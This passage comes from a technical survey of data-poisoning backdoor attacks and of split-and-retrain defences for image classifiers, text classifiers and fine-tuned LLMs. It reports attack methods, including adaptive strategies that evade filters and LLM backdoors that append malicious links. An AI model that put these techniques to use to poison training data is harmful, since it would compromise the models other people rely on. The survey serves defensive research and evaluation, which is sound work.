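where R is the ordinary loss on the kept set. U falls as the model gives the suspects' labels less probability, and D measures how far the model's predictions on the suspects are from CLIP's.

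CLIP matters more for this repair than for finding clean-label poison. With R and U but not D, the average ASR for the three clean-label attacks was still 93.8%. This may be because U only trains the model on what not to predict, while CLIP's probabilities give it something to predict instead. A new network trained on the kept set might not need CLIP's probabilities, because it would have no backdoor to remove.

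CGD depends on CLIP, which does badly on some datasets. In tests of CGD on 17 datasets, with CTRL as the clean-label attack, the ASR stayed below 1% on twelve and reached 9.7% at worst. The five higher figures included datasets where CLIP does well and datasets where it does badly. The ASR was 8.3% on Food101, where CLIP is 88.8% accurate, and 8.6% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs where it is only 13.4% accurate. The dirty-label attack BPP kept an ASR of 100% on SVHN. A weak outside model therefore seems more dangerous with dirty-label poison, which CGD relies on CLIP to find.

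SigLIP and ImageBind, two other models that connect images with text, also worked in place of CLIP, with an average ASR of 0.7% against the clean-label attacks. The outside model could itself contain a backdoor, but the researchers tested this only with the BadNets patch. In that test, CGD still removed the backdoor from the suspect model, and CLIP's own backdoor did not carry over to it.

CGD needs enough poison to make the early-learning signal visible. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or a tenth of the target class, it reduced the attack success rate from 80.4% to 0.0% for SIG, from 68.3% to 2.8% for CLB and from 55.3% to 4.6% for CTRL. The undefended attacks were also weaker at that poisoning rate.

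CGD lowers accuracy more against clean-label attacks on other datasets. Average accuracy under these attacks fell from 98.4% to 94.7% on GTSRB and from 51.6% to 48.7% on an ImageNet subset. Under BadNets and Blend on GTSRB, it fell by only 0.1 points. With CGD, the average attack success rate of clean-label attacks was at most 2.8% on both datasets. On the ImageNet subset, however, that rate was only 48.1% without a defence, so CGD had less to remove there.

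The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee for the split. Let α be the share of clean-label poison expected to fall outside the tenth of images with the lowest loss. For n poisoned images, the chance that recall is lower than 1 − α − ε is at most

exp(−2nε²)

With 2,500 images and ε = 0.05, this is about four in a million. But the result does not establish how large α is, and α could be large if the model learns the trigger slowly. The result also requires a scoring model that has not trained on the images it scores, whereas CGD's suspect model has. The paper acknowledges both limits and relies on its experiments for support.

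### Removing noise from the images

UltraClean ignores the label and looks for the trigger as a kind of noise. Zhao and Lao first train a network on the whole set, then make two smoothed copies of every image. For one copy, they replace each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated spots. For the other, they use a weighted average that gives more weight to pixels whose surroundings look similar.

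If v is the network's list of probabilities for the original image, and v₁ and v₂ are the lists for the copies, the score is

s = ‖v − v₁‖₁ + ‖v − v₂‖₁

where each term adds up the absolute changes in probability over all classes. Suppose the probability of "cat" falls from 0.98 to 0.40 in the median copy and to 0.90 in the averaged copy. The lost probability moves to other classes, so each fall counts twice and the score is 1.16 + 0.16 = 1.32. The maximum is 4. UltraClean removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the others.

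Zhao and Lao tested the method on CLB with 2,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and on SIG with 148 poisoned images in a 4,772-image subset of GTSRB. The defender did not know the target class:

| Attack | Share of data removed | Poison caught | Poisoned images left | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLB | None | – | 2,000 | 99.98% | 87.73% |
| CLB | 10% | 88.80% | 224 | 74.95% | 87.29% |
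| CLB | 20% | 94.65% | 107 | 52.94% | 86.66% |
| CLB | 30% | 97.40% | 52 | 1.59% | 85.00% |
| SIG | None | – | 148 | 51.53% | 95.49% |
| SIG | 10% | 9.45% | 134 | 40.08% | 96.52% |
| SIG | 20% | 25.00% | 111 | 10.69% | 93.40% |
| SIG | 30% | 39.86% | 89 | 1.91% | 88.54% |

The defence missed 107 of the 2,000 CLB images. These made up 0.27% of the remaining data, and the backdoor still worked about half the time. Getting the poison rate below 0.27% required discarding 30% of the data, nearly all of it clean.

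UltraClean barely detects SIG. Removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the images at random would catch the same share of the poison, and UltraClean did only slightly better than this at its highest setting. Poison still made up 2.7% of the remaining data, compared with 3.1% before. Yet the ASR fell from 51.5% to 1.9%. Discussing a similar case, Zhao and Lao suggest that the images their method catches may contribute most to the backdoor. The attack was also weak before filtering, and the final model lost seven points of accuracy. The low ASR is therefore poor evidence that the filter can detect SIG's faint wave.

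Knowing the target class helps only partly. Zhao and Lao repeated the SIG test on ten target classes, poisoning 30% of each class and limiting the search to that class. UltraClean caught between 47% and 92% of the poison. The attack success rate ended below 20% for six classes but between 37% and 62% for the other four.

The choice of smoothing also matters. On the whole CIFAR-10 set at the 30% setting, using the median copy alone caught 97.65% of the CLB poison, while using the averaged copy alone caught 2.5%, far less than random selection would. Averaging evidently leaves the patch intact, so predictions change less for poisoned images than for clean ones. Combining the copies protects the defender from choosing the wrong one, but it did not make the method work against SIG.

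### Poison without a trigger

Some clean-label attacks target a single test image and add nothing to it. The attacker might want the trained model to label one photograph of a ship "cat" while still labelling every other ship correctly. Because these attacks have no trigger, they are not backdoors in the usual sense.

Poison Frogs, from 2018, does this by feature collision. The attacker starts with a real cat b and the chosen ship t, and looks for a new image x that minimises

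‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the network's features. The first term brings the image close to the ship in the features, and the second keeps it looking like the cat. An honest person will label it "cat". When the network learns to call that point in the feature space "cat", it may classify the nearby ship the same way. The attack works best when the defender reuses a trained network and adjusts only its last part, because training all the layers can move the two images apart again.

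Witches' Brew, from 2021, matches gradients instead. A gradient gives the direction in which a training step should change the model's weights. The attacker makes small changes to a group of correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for the chosen ship labelled "cat". If g is the gradient of the ship and h that of the poison, the attacker minimises

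1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

which is zero when the two directions are identical. Each training step on the poison then also pushes the model towards calling the ship "cat", even though the ship is not in the training set.

An ordinary ASR cannot describe these attacks, because there is no trigger to add to thousands of test images. A single attack either changes the model's label for its chosen image or doesn't, so researchers have to repeat the whole attack on many chosen images and count the successes, training at least one model each time. Ten failures in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 26%. Clean accuracy doesn't help either, since one wrong answer among 10,000 test images changes it by 0.01 percentage points.

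The signals that splitting methods use are also likely to be weaker for these poisons. They share no pattern that a network must learn, so ABL, HARVEY and ABCS have little to detect. Their labels help ASD and DBD no more than the labels of other clean-label poisons do.

Other filters use different signs of poisoning. Deep k-nearest neighbours, from 2019, compares each training image with the images whose features are closest to it, and removes the image if most of these neighbours have another label. This suits feature collision, because a poisoned cat image whose features have moved close to those of ships will have mostly ships as neighbours. The method would be less suited to a backdoor with thousands of poisoned images, because they could be each other's neighbours and share a label. EPIC, from 2022, drops images during training if their gradients are isolated from those of other examples.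 It relies on effective poison having to pull the model in an unusual direction. The success of both filters is measured by counting chosen images, so their results can't be compared directly with the ASRs of HARVEY or ABCS.

Zhao and Lao tested UltraClean on two attacks that use the same techniques but have triggers. Hidden Trigger, from 2020, uses feature collision to make an image from the target class resemble a triggered image from another class. The trigger never appears in the training set. When 400 such images were mixed with more than a million from ImageNet, UltraClean removed 4% of the data, including 83.5% of the poison, and the attack success rate fell from 48% to zero. When the search covered only the target class, UltraClean caught between 72% and 100% of the poison, whereas spectral signatures caught none in eight of ten classes.

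Sleeper Agent, from 2022, uses gradient matching. UltraClean caught only half of its poison on CIFAR-10, but the attack success rate (ASR) still fell from 85.3% to 5.7%. Both attacks add fine noise that smoothing can disturb. Triggerless poisons contain similar noise, so UltraClean might detect some of them too, but these experiments included only attacks with a trigger.

### Attacks missing from the main tests

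Only some clean-label attacks remain hard to find. CLB, in the form that most papers use, is no longer hard for HARVEY, ABCS or V&B on CIFAR-10. That form needs half of a class to be poisoned, so the network has many poisoned images to learn from, and their correct labels don't hide how quickly it learns them. SIG and CTRL remain hard for DBD and ASD. CGD stops both attacks on CIFAR-10, but only its own developers have reported this.

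The main comparisons for HARVEY and ABCS include only one clean-label attack, CLB. ABL's success against SIG and CTRL suggests that methods based on early learning could handle such attacks. But SIG was one of the slower attacks to learn in Li and colleagues' tests, and HARVEY is unreliable against Low Frequency, another faint pattern. ABCS handled Low Frequency well, so it may do better than HARVEY against clean-label attacks.

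These comparisons, like those for CGD and UltraClean, leave out Narcissus, Poison Frogs and Witches' Brew. Narcissus would be a hard test for the best splitting methods, because it needs few altered images and its trigger resembles features that the network should learn. A split that removes the images that look most like cats could discard many typical cats before removing all the poisoned images.

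## Can a split hold against an attacker who knows the method?

In most of the comparisons above, the attacker knows nothing about the defence. A real attacker could read the paper that describes it, run the published code and choose poison to evade the defence. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Adaptive Blend, for example, targets filters that look for clusters in a network's features.

### Why every split needs an assumption

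*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* questions the usual view of poisoned images as outliers. That view comes from robust statistics, where most of the data follow a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. Its methods can offer guarantees because they start from a description of normal data, such as that values far from the average are about as rare as in a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

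The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. In a second demonstration, they changed no training data. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to a test image was enough to make a model choose that label. Similarly, on CIFAR-10, adding antlers to pictures of other things shifts a model's predictions towards "deer".

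The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A backdoor needs a pattern that appears in some training images and goes with one label.
2. Ordinary features, such as antlers, fit the same description.
3. An attacker can therefore pick a pattern that an honest dataset might have contained, so the same training set could come from an attack or from ordinary collection.
4. A filter that receives only the training set must give the same answer in both cases. It either misses the attack or throws out legitimate images.

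Defence is still possible. A person who finds a coloured square on 2,500 pictures labelled "cat", few of which show cats, will rightly suspect tampering, but only because they already know what photographs and labels normally look like. A defence needs a source of such knowledge, and an attacker who learns what it assumes can try to make the assumption false. Defences that expect a small trigger fail against the hat, and those that expect poison to conflict with the ordinary task can fail against clean-label attacks. An outside model such as CLIP would not help with the hats either, because "cat" is the correct label for a cat in a hat.

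### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes an assumption of its own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, the researchers imagine training many models on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the average output on images with a given feature, when the training subset contains exactly k other images with that feature. The output here is a margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the given label over the alternatives. The strength of the feature is then

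s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more example. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model a good deal with that breed, while one more photograph with sky in it changes very little. To illustrate the definition, the researchers put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, changed the labels to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the set. Few defenders could afford that, and the practical algorithm uses a cheaper approximation. It flags the images that contain the strongest feature and removes them.

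The argument for assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature is that a backdoor has to be strong to be useful. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that feature as the trigger instead, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. But a defender might still have a reason, because removing the images that support a natural feature lowers accuracy and leaves the planted backdoor in place. Adaptive Blend also weakens the link between strength and usefulness, because its trigger is weaker in training than in use.

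ABL, HARVEY and ABCS rely on the related idea that a model learns the trigger unusually early. ASD and DBD rely mainly on labels that do not fit the pictures. By the argument above, each method must have a blind spot, but the argument does not show how hard it would be for an attacker to exploit. Estimating that takes experiments, and the ASD, HARVEY and ABCS papers each report some on their own method.

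### ASD against an optimised trigger

In its last stage, ASD trains a copy of its model for one epoch and keeps the images whose loss falls least. Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the whole dataset and knows the type of network, but cannot interfere with the training. This attacker trains a clean model, then adjusts a faint pattern covering the whole image until training on a poisoned image would barely change that model. If training on poisoned images also barely changed ASD's copy, their loss would hardly fall and ASD would keep them.

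Without a defence, the attack reached an ASR of 99.8%. Under ASD it reached 1.4%, with 93.6% accuracy. The appendix repeats the test with triggers of different strengths and adds two other defences. The strength is the largest change to any pixel, in steps on the 255-step brightness scale:

| Trigger strength | ASR under ABL | ASR under DBD | ASR under ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
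| 8 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 32 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The appendix gives no results without a defence for the three weaker triggers, so the numbers in the first row may be low partly because the attack was weak. The trigger clearly works at strengths of 8 and above, since it defeats ABL.

Gao and colleagues tried a second attack, which makes the average features of poisoned images resemble those of the target class so that ASD's semi-supervised training will assign them the target label on its own. The ASR was 99.9% without a defence and 1.5% with ASD.

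The ASD paper suggests that both triggers failed because they transferred poorly. The attacker fitted each trigger to one finished model, whereas ASD's model keeps changing as the split changes and learns from many images without their labels. Training the attacker's model with a semi-supervised loss, as ASD does, still left the attack success rate below 5%.

If that explanation is right, the attacker was targeting the wrong model. An attacker with the dataset and the public code could run ASD and check a trigger against the models it produces, but neither test included this. Such an attack might also fail, because the attacker would still not know the defender's random seed or seed samples, but it would be a harder test of the defence. The first attack also has a design flaw. Its objective rewards small gradients on poisoned images and large ones on clean images, but the choice of trigger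 cannot affect the gradients on clean images, because those images do not contain the trigger and the attacker's model is fixed.

ASD did worse against Adaptive Blend, an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to fool a different kind of filter. For some triggers, it also did worse when four of its seed samples were poisoned.

### HARVEY against a duplicated photograph

HARVEY treats whatever a model learns fastest as suspect, so Zhao and Wressnegger tested it against an attacker who adds harmless data that is also fast to learn. The attacker replaces part of CIFAR-10 with copies of a single airplane photograph, which a network soon memorises. The attacker hopes that HARVEY's reference model will specialise in the copies instead of the poison. In one version the target class is "airplane", like the copied picture, and in the other it is "automobile".

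Across six types of trigger and both versions, the highest ASR was 2.57%, for WaNet with "airplane" as the target. None of the other eleven results exceeded 1.2%. Accuracy was affected more, ranging from 90.4% to 92.3% in the first version and from 88.1% to 90.9% in the second, compared with about 93% in HARVEY's ordinary tests. Some of that loss comes from the attack itself, because the copies replace real training images. The paper doesn't report accuracy for undefended training on the same data, which would show how much.

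HARVEY probably withstood the copies because it treats every image with a loss below the threshold as a suspect, so the copies can join the suspect set without pushing the poisoned images out. The published scores for the WaNet case fit this explanation. If 5,000 images were poisoned as usual, the scores imply a suspect set of about 13,000, of which some 8,400 were not poisoned. About 190 poisoned images stayed in the kept set, compared with 73 in the ordinary test.

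The duplication test adds a distraction but doesn't challenge HARVEY's main assumption, that the model learns the poison early. The obvious attack is therefore to make the poison slow to learn. Adaptive Blend probably does this, and Qi and colleagues had published it at least two years before HARVEY. When Zhao and Wressnegger tried it on HARVEY a year after HARVEY was published, the attack success rate was 75.4%.

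### ABCS against six strategies

The tests in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* come closer to the assumption behind the method. ABCS keeps the images about which the model stays uncertain longest, and most of the attackers try to make poisoned images more uncertain. The table gives the highest average ASR that each strategy achieved against ABCS on CIFAR-10:

| What the attacker does | Highest ASR under ABCS |
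|---|---|
| Poisons the images with the highest cumulative entropy | 11.7% (Adaptive Blend) |
| Refines that choice over several rounds of training | 3.2% (WaNet) |
| Takes all the poisoned images from one class | Below 5% on average |
| Removes the least informative half of the dataset before poisoning it | 4.4% (WaNet) |
| Spreads four kinds of trigger over the poisoned images | 2.1% (WaNet) |
| Gives some of the poisoned images random labels | 30.0% (IAB) |

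The more elaborate search in the second row did no better than the simple ranking in the first. For WaNet, the simple ranking gave an ASR of 6.4% under ABCS, while the search gave 3.2% after five rounds and 2.4% after ten.

ABCS relies on many images being redundant, so this attacker removes half the dataset to leave few redundant images to discard. ABCS adjusted by keeping about 76% of what remained, and lost between 1.2 and 1.9 points of accuracy. Under WaNet, about 260 of the kept images (1.4%) were still poisoned, but the attack success rate was only 4.4%, compared with 71.9% without a defence.

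The attacker did best by giving some of the poisoned images, which still carry the trigger, a random label instead of the target. This makes the trigger a less reliable predictor of the label, so the model's predictions on poisoned images stay uncertain for longer. With Blend and large shares of random labels, predictions were often more uncertain on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first 30 epochs, which is the opposite of what ABCS needs. The correctly labelled images in Adaptive Blend have much the same effect.

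The next table shows the ASR under ABCS as the share of random labels rises. The last column gives the ASR without a defence when half of the labels are random:

| Attack | None random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random | No defence, 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.0% | 3.4% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 73.2% |
| Blend | 0.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 64.7% |
| IAB | 1.2% | 5.7% | 9.8% | 30.0% | 71.3% |
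| WaNet | 0.9% | 3.3% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 78.6% |
| ISSBA | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% | 65.9% |
| Low Frequency | 3.0% | 8.9% | 11.5% | 24.0% | 71.4% |
| Adaptive Blend | 5.7% | 13.9% | 15.9% | 15.7% | 33.1% |

In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, giving half of the poisoned images random labels raises the IAB attack's success rate against ABCS from 1.2% to 30%. The paper presents this as a trade-off for the attacker, because random labels also weaken the attack on an undefended model, but an attacker who expects the defender to use ABCS has little reason to care about undefended models. The paper's main comparison counts a defence as failed only when the ASR exceeds 50%. ABCS never fails by that standard, but a road-sign classifier that misreads almost one in three stop signs carrying the trigger would still be dangerous.

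### Judging a defender's own attack

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the next attack might succeed. It is weaker still when the defence's designers also designed the attack, since they can stop looking for stronger attacks once the defence has survived. The 30% for ABCS is therefore more informative than the 1.4% for ASD, because it shows roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing the method.

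HARVEY's history also illustrates the problem of incentives. Its developers found only small weaknesses in it until they introduced its successor, when they found a large one. ABCS has passed more tests than HARVEY had at the same stage, but its own developers chose the tests and tried each attack strategy separately. An attacker could combine two strategies, for instance by giving random labels to poisoned images that were already hard to classify.

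### Poison that passes a filter and lowers accuracy

An adaptive attacker may want the model to make more mistakes in general, rather than to plant a backdoor. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) studied this kind of attack against data sanitisation, which removes unusual examples before training, such as those far from their class average. It found that poison could pass these filters and still do serious damage.

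A filter has to allow some variety, or it would also remove unusual clean examples. An attacker who knows roughly how much it allows can keep the poisoned examples within that limit. Clean examples near the limit differ from the average in many directions, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, but the attacker can choose poisoned examples whose effects add up. The filter also learns what is normal from data that include the poison. If the poisoned examples resemble each other, each has close neighbours with the same label, so a filter that compares neighbours treats it as ordinary.

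Testing the model on trusted data would show this kind of damage but wouldn't identify the examples responsible, and methods that look for a trigger may find nothing. A filter can also add to the damage. In HARVEY's duplication test, the backdoor failed, but the defence set aside thousands of clean images and accuracy fell. An attacker who only wanted to make the model worse might be satisfied with that result.

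### A guarantee that depends on the features

Some defences have a mathematical proof that holds against every attack meeting its conditions, including attacks not yet invented. Their protection then depends on whether an attacker can avoid those conditions. SPECTRE, the filter based on robust estimates of normal variation, has such a proof.

A simplified example with two directions in a network's features shows what the estimates are for. Suppose clean images of one class have a standard deviation of 10 in direction A and 1 in direction B. The attacker poisons 3% of the class, and the poisoned images are shifted by 4 in direction B. The variance in A is 100. In B it is

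1 + 0.03 × 0.97 × 4² ≈ 1.47

An ordinary spectral method selects the direction with the largest variance, which is A, so it misses the poison in B. SPECTRE first rescales every direction by its variation in clean data. This brings the variance in A down to 1 and leaves B at 1.47, so the poisoned direction now has the larger variance. The method works only if the defender can estimate the clean variation from poisoned data. An ordinary estimate would include the poison, so the variance in B would also be divided by 1.47, and both directions would end up with a variance of exactly 1.

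The guarantee holds only if the poison is a small minority and its average lies far from the clean average in these rescaled units. Guarantees from robust statistics usually also require well-behaved clean data, with few extreme values, and the clean features of a real network may not meet that requirement. The attacker also has some influence over the gap between the averages, because the network learns its features from the poisoned set. If the shift in the example were 1 instead of 4, the variance in B would be only 1.03, which is hard to tell from chance. Adaptive Blend shrinks the gap in this way, and SPECTRE fails to catch most of its poison. This does not contradict the proof, which does not cover poison that lies close to the clean data.

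### Voting instead of judging

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, avoids the question of which images look suspicious. It also splits the training set, but makes no attempt to separate clean images from poisoned ones:

1. Divide the training set into many groups by a fixed rule that takes no account of whether an image looks poisoned.
2. Train a separate model on each group, using nothing from the other groups.
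3. Let every model vote on each new image, and give the image the label with the most votes.

A poisoned image can influence only the model trained on its own group. Suppose a defender divides CIFAR-10 into 50 groups of 1,000 images, and the models vote on a picture of a ship. "Ship" gets 34 votes, "cat" gets 9 and other labels share the remaining 7. In the worst case, one altered training image turns one vote for "ship" into a vote for "cat", which cuts the lead of 25 by two. After twelve such changes "ship" still wins by 22 votes to 21. After thirteen, "cat" wins by 22 to 21. The result is therefore certain to withstand twelve altered images. In general, if the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number is

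(a − b) / 2, rounded down

provided that the winning label also wins ties. If the runner-up would win a tie, the defender subtracts one from the lead before halving it.

The defender can use this result without a clean dataset. The models that vote may already have trained on poison, but by the same count, if the attacker altered no more than twelve images, undoing those changes could not change the winner. The ship therefore gets the same label that models trained on the original data would have given it, though that label may still be wrong. This holds for patches, blended triggers, clean-label poison and attacks on a single picture, however much the attacker knows.

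The number of altered images that the defence is certified to withstand depends on how the defender forms the groups. If an image's group depends on its pixels, altering the image may move it from one group to another. It can then affect two votes instead of one, which halves the certified number.

The number of groups also sets a ceiling. Even a unanimous vote can survive changes to only half of the models. For CIFAR-10, with one vote affected per altered image, that gives:

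| Groups | Training images per model | Most altered images that a vote can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 (0.05% of the set) |
| 250 | 200 | 125 (0.25%) |
| 1,000 | 50 | 500 (1%) |
| 5,000 | 10 | 2,500 (5%) |

The defender would need 5,000 models to cover the 2,500 poisoned images in the running example. Each model would be trained on an average of one image per class, and all of them would have to agree. A classifier built this way could not be useful. The guarantee is more practical when the training set is very large and the attacker can alter only a handful of images, because each group can then hold enough data to train a reasonable model.

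Accuracy falls as the groups get smaller, especially on unusual images. A group of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images has about 100 cats, and perhaps none in near darkness. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the underlying assumption is that, in the clean data, every feature the model needs occurs in more images than the attacker can alter. Real datasets do not seem to meet this assumption, because many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few images. The paper concludes that DPA can certify protection against only a limited number of poisoned images while keeping its accuracy competitive.

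Filtering the data with HARVEY or ABCS before the vote would void the guarantee, because these filters train on the whole dataset. A single poisoned image could change which images they remove from every group, and so affect every vote.

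## Does the method carry over to text and large language models?

Splitting and retraining works on text classifiers, but it has some of the same weaknesses as it does on images. For models that write text, there is less evidence, and it covers only fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

### Text classifiers

Many tests use SST-2, a set of 67,349 training texts from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. An attacker can insert a rare string such as "cf" into positive reviews and label them negative. The string serves the same purpose as the square in the corner of an image. Other attacks insert a whole sentence, rewrite each text in an unusual sentence structure, or swap words for synonyms in a pattern that the classifier can learn.

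He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SEEP*, split such data in these steps:

1. Fine-tune a classifier on the whole set for three epochs. After each one, record p, the probability that it gives to each text's label.
2. Average 1/(1 − p) over the epochs and put the 1% of texts with the highest averages in the suspect set.
3. For each suspect, find the five nearest texts in the features of the last hidden layer and add them to the suspect set.
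4. Repeat the third step with the new suspects, and stop when they lie too far from the first ones.
5. Discard the suspects and fine-tune a new model on the rest.

The formula in the second step exaggerates differences between confident predictions. Suppose a poisoned text has probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9995 in the three epochs, and an easy clean one has 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. Their average probabilities are close, at 0.996 and 0.953, but their scores are about 1,033 and 48. When He and colleagues used the plain average instead, the first suspects included clean texts, whose neighbours then became suspects too. Under the synonym attack, the method removed 46% of the clean texts in SST-2, compared with 5.7% with the usual score.

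The main tests poisoned 20% of the data and fine-tuned BERT-base, a small language model that developers often adapt for classification. The last column gives the ASR of a model trained only on clean data:

| Trigger (SST-2) | Poison missed | Clean texts discarded | ASR, no defence | ASR, SEEP | ASR, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.00% | 0.29% | 100% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 0.00% | 0.03% | 100% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
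| Sentence structure | 0.10% | 5.76% | 95.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Synonyms | 9.53% | 5.73% | 97.7% | 29.4% | 22.4% |

SEEP therefore removed nearly all of the first three backdoors, although an ASR of 10% would look like a partial failure on CIFAR-10. Text triggers can change what a text means. In one of the paper's examples, the synonym attack changed "clown" to "performer" in a tweet from a dataset of offensive tweets, and a model that then classifies the tweet as inoffensive is arguably right. Even the clean model had an ASR of about 50% under the synonym attack on that dataset.

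The synonym attack is harder for SEEP because the model takes longer to learn the trigger. Ranking texts by confidence alone, without the search for neighbours, left the attack's ASR on SST-2 at 95.6%. The search helps a lot, but a few missed texts can still do damage. On AG News, a set of news reports in four classes, SEEP missed 0.62% of the synonym poison, or about 130 of 21,600 texts, yet the ASR was still 20.1%, compared with 1.3% for the clean model. Those 130 texts made up less than 0.2% of the kept set, a share that did little harm in the CIFAR-10 tests of HARVEY and ABCS.

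ABCS, which keeps the examples that a model stays unsure about longest, does about as well as SEEP on SST-2. With rare words as the trigger, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* reports 92.3% accuracy and a 4.9% ASR for ABCS, against 92.6% and 7.4% for SEEP. With a sentence-structure trigger, ABCS has 91.7% accuracy and a 12.7% ASR, against 91.5% and 10.0% for SEEP. These differences are too small to favour either method, since a clean model's ASR is 7.0% for the first trigger and 10.1% for the second. The researchers also copied SEEP's figures from its paper because, they say, its code wasn't public, though that paper links to a repository. Their comparison leaves out the synonym attack, which SEEP was least effective against.

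Methods from the image literature gave erratic results in the SEEP tests. Activation clustering missed over 99% of the poisoned examples on AG News. On SST-2, ABL held the attack success rate below 1% for both insertion attacks but left it above 92% for the sentence-structure and synonym attacks. On AG News, it stopped the sentence-structure and synonym attacks but failed against the insertion attacks.

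CUBE, a filter from 2022, also looks for clusters. It groups the training texts by their features in a model's last hidden layer and removes the outlying clusters. Rare poison may not form a noticeable cluster. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) poisoned 0.3% of SST-2, or about 200 texts, and CUBE cut the ASR of the two strongest attacks, one of them the paper's own, only from 95.6% to 92.2% and from 93.5% to 91.1%. SEEP has results only down to 1% poison, where it cut the synonym attack's ASR on SST-2 from 83.9% to 26.3%.

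The method can also work on larger models, at least when they only choose between two labels. He et al. fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models with about seven billion parameters each, as SST-2 classifiers. SEEP cut the synonym attack's ASR from about 98% to 18.3% and 16.8%, and accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points.

### What changes when the model writes text

A model that generates text has no fixed set of classes, so there may be no target class. The attacker might want the model to produce a link to a malicious site, an answer to a dangerous question or nonsense. Methods that examine one class at a time, such as spectral signatures, or that fill quotas by class, as ASD does at first, have no classes to group the examples by.

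The poisoned answer may also be a good one with something added. A picture of a ship labelled "cat" is mislabelled, but a correct answer followed by an invitation to click on a link still answers the question. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), rather than to ten classes. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, argue that this rules out defences built on a classifier's short list of probabilities.

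Researchers also need new ways to measure success. Wu and colleagues measure both accuracy and ASR by counting answers that exactly match the expected text. They treat both figures as lower bounds, because a slightly different answer can still be correct or contain the attacker's link.

### Filtering fine-tuning data

GraCeFul, a filter by Wu and colleagues, groups training examples by how each would change the model. For each example, it computes the gradient for the weights of the model's output layer. It treats this large grid of numbers like an image and breaks it down into low and high frequencies. It keeps the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies and compresses them to 32 numbers. It then divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one.

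"Without retraining" in the title means that the filter does not first fine-tune the model on the poisoned data. The developer still fine-tunes the model on the kept data afterwards, so the method is a form of splitting and training.

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets with Llama-2-7B and 10% poison. The attacker inserted a trigger in the question and added a sentence with a malicious link to the correct answer. CUBE and GraCeFul both cut the ASR to 0% on every dataset, for all three of the triggers tried. They differed in accuracy, shown here for the rare-word trigger:

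| Dataset | ASR, no defence | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, CUBE | Accuracy, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 99.21% | 47.19% | 38.09% | 45.72% |
| FreebaseQA | 99.30% | 63.45% | 60.45% | 63.55% |
| NQ | 97.80% | 74.25% | 72.70% | 73.25% |
| CoQA | 95.98% | 70.68% | 66.87% | 71.89% |

CUBE found all the poisoned examples but also discarded too many clean ones. Its F1 score on WebQA implies a precision of about 33%, so it discarded roughly 30% of the dataset to remove the 10% that was poisoned. Llama-2-7B scored 29.3% on WebQA before any fine-tuning, so discarding those clean examples erased about half of the gain from fine-tuning. GraCeFul's precision on WebQA was close to 100%. It missed about 13% of the poisoned examples, but these were apparently too few to leave a measurable backdoor.

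Defences that did not filter the data fared worse. CleanGen, which compares the model with a second one during generation, cut the ASR on NQ to 0.05% but lowered accuracy from 74% to 33%. MuScleLoRA, which restricts what the model can learn in fine-tuning, left the ASR on NQ at 82.7%.

GraCeFul depends on taking gradients from the right part of the model. When Wu and colleagues used the first layer instead of the last, the attack success rate on FreebaseQA was between 60% and 99%. Like other clustering methods, GraCeFul would also discard part of a clean dataset.

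The result may also depend on the attack used. Every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence, so the poisoned examples probably pushed the output layer in much the same direction. The experiments did not include a backdoor that makes a model comply with many different harmful requests, in which case the answers would have no shared sentence. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) cites another filter of the same kind as GraCeFul, a 2025 method that uses distances between examples of the same class.

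Other filters fail on fine-tuning data. One simple filter removes texts with high perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts them. In the attack described in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025), the poisoned texts had lower perplexity on average than the clean ones, so this filter could not single them out.

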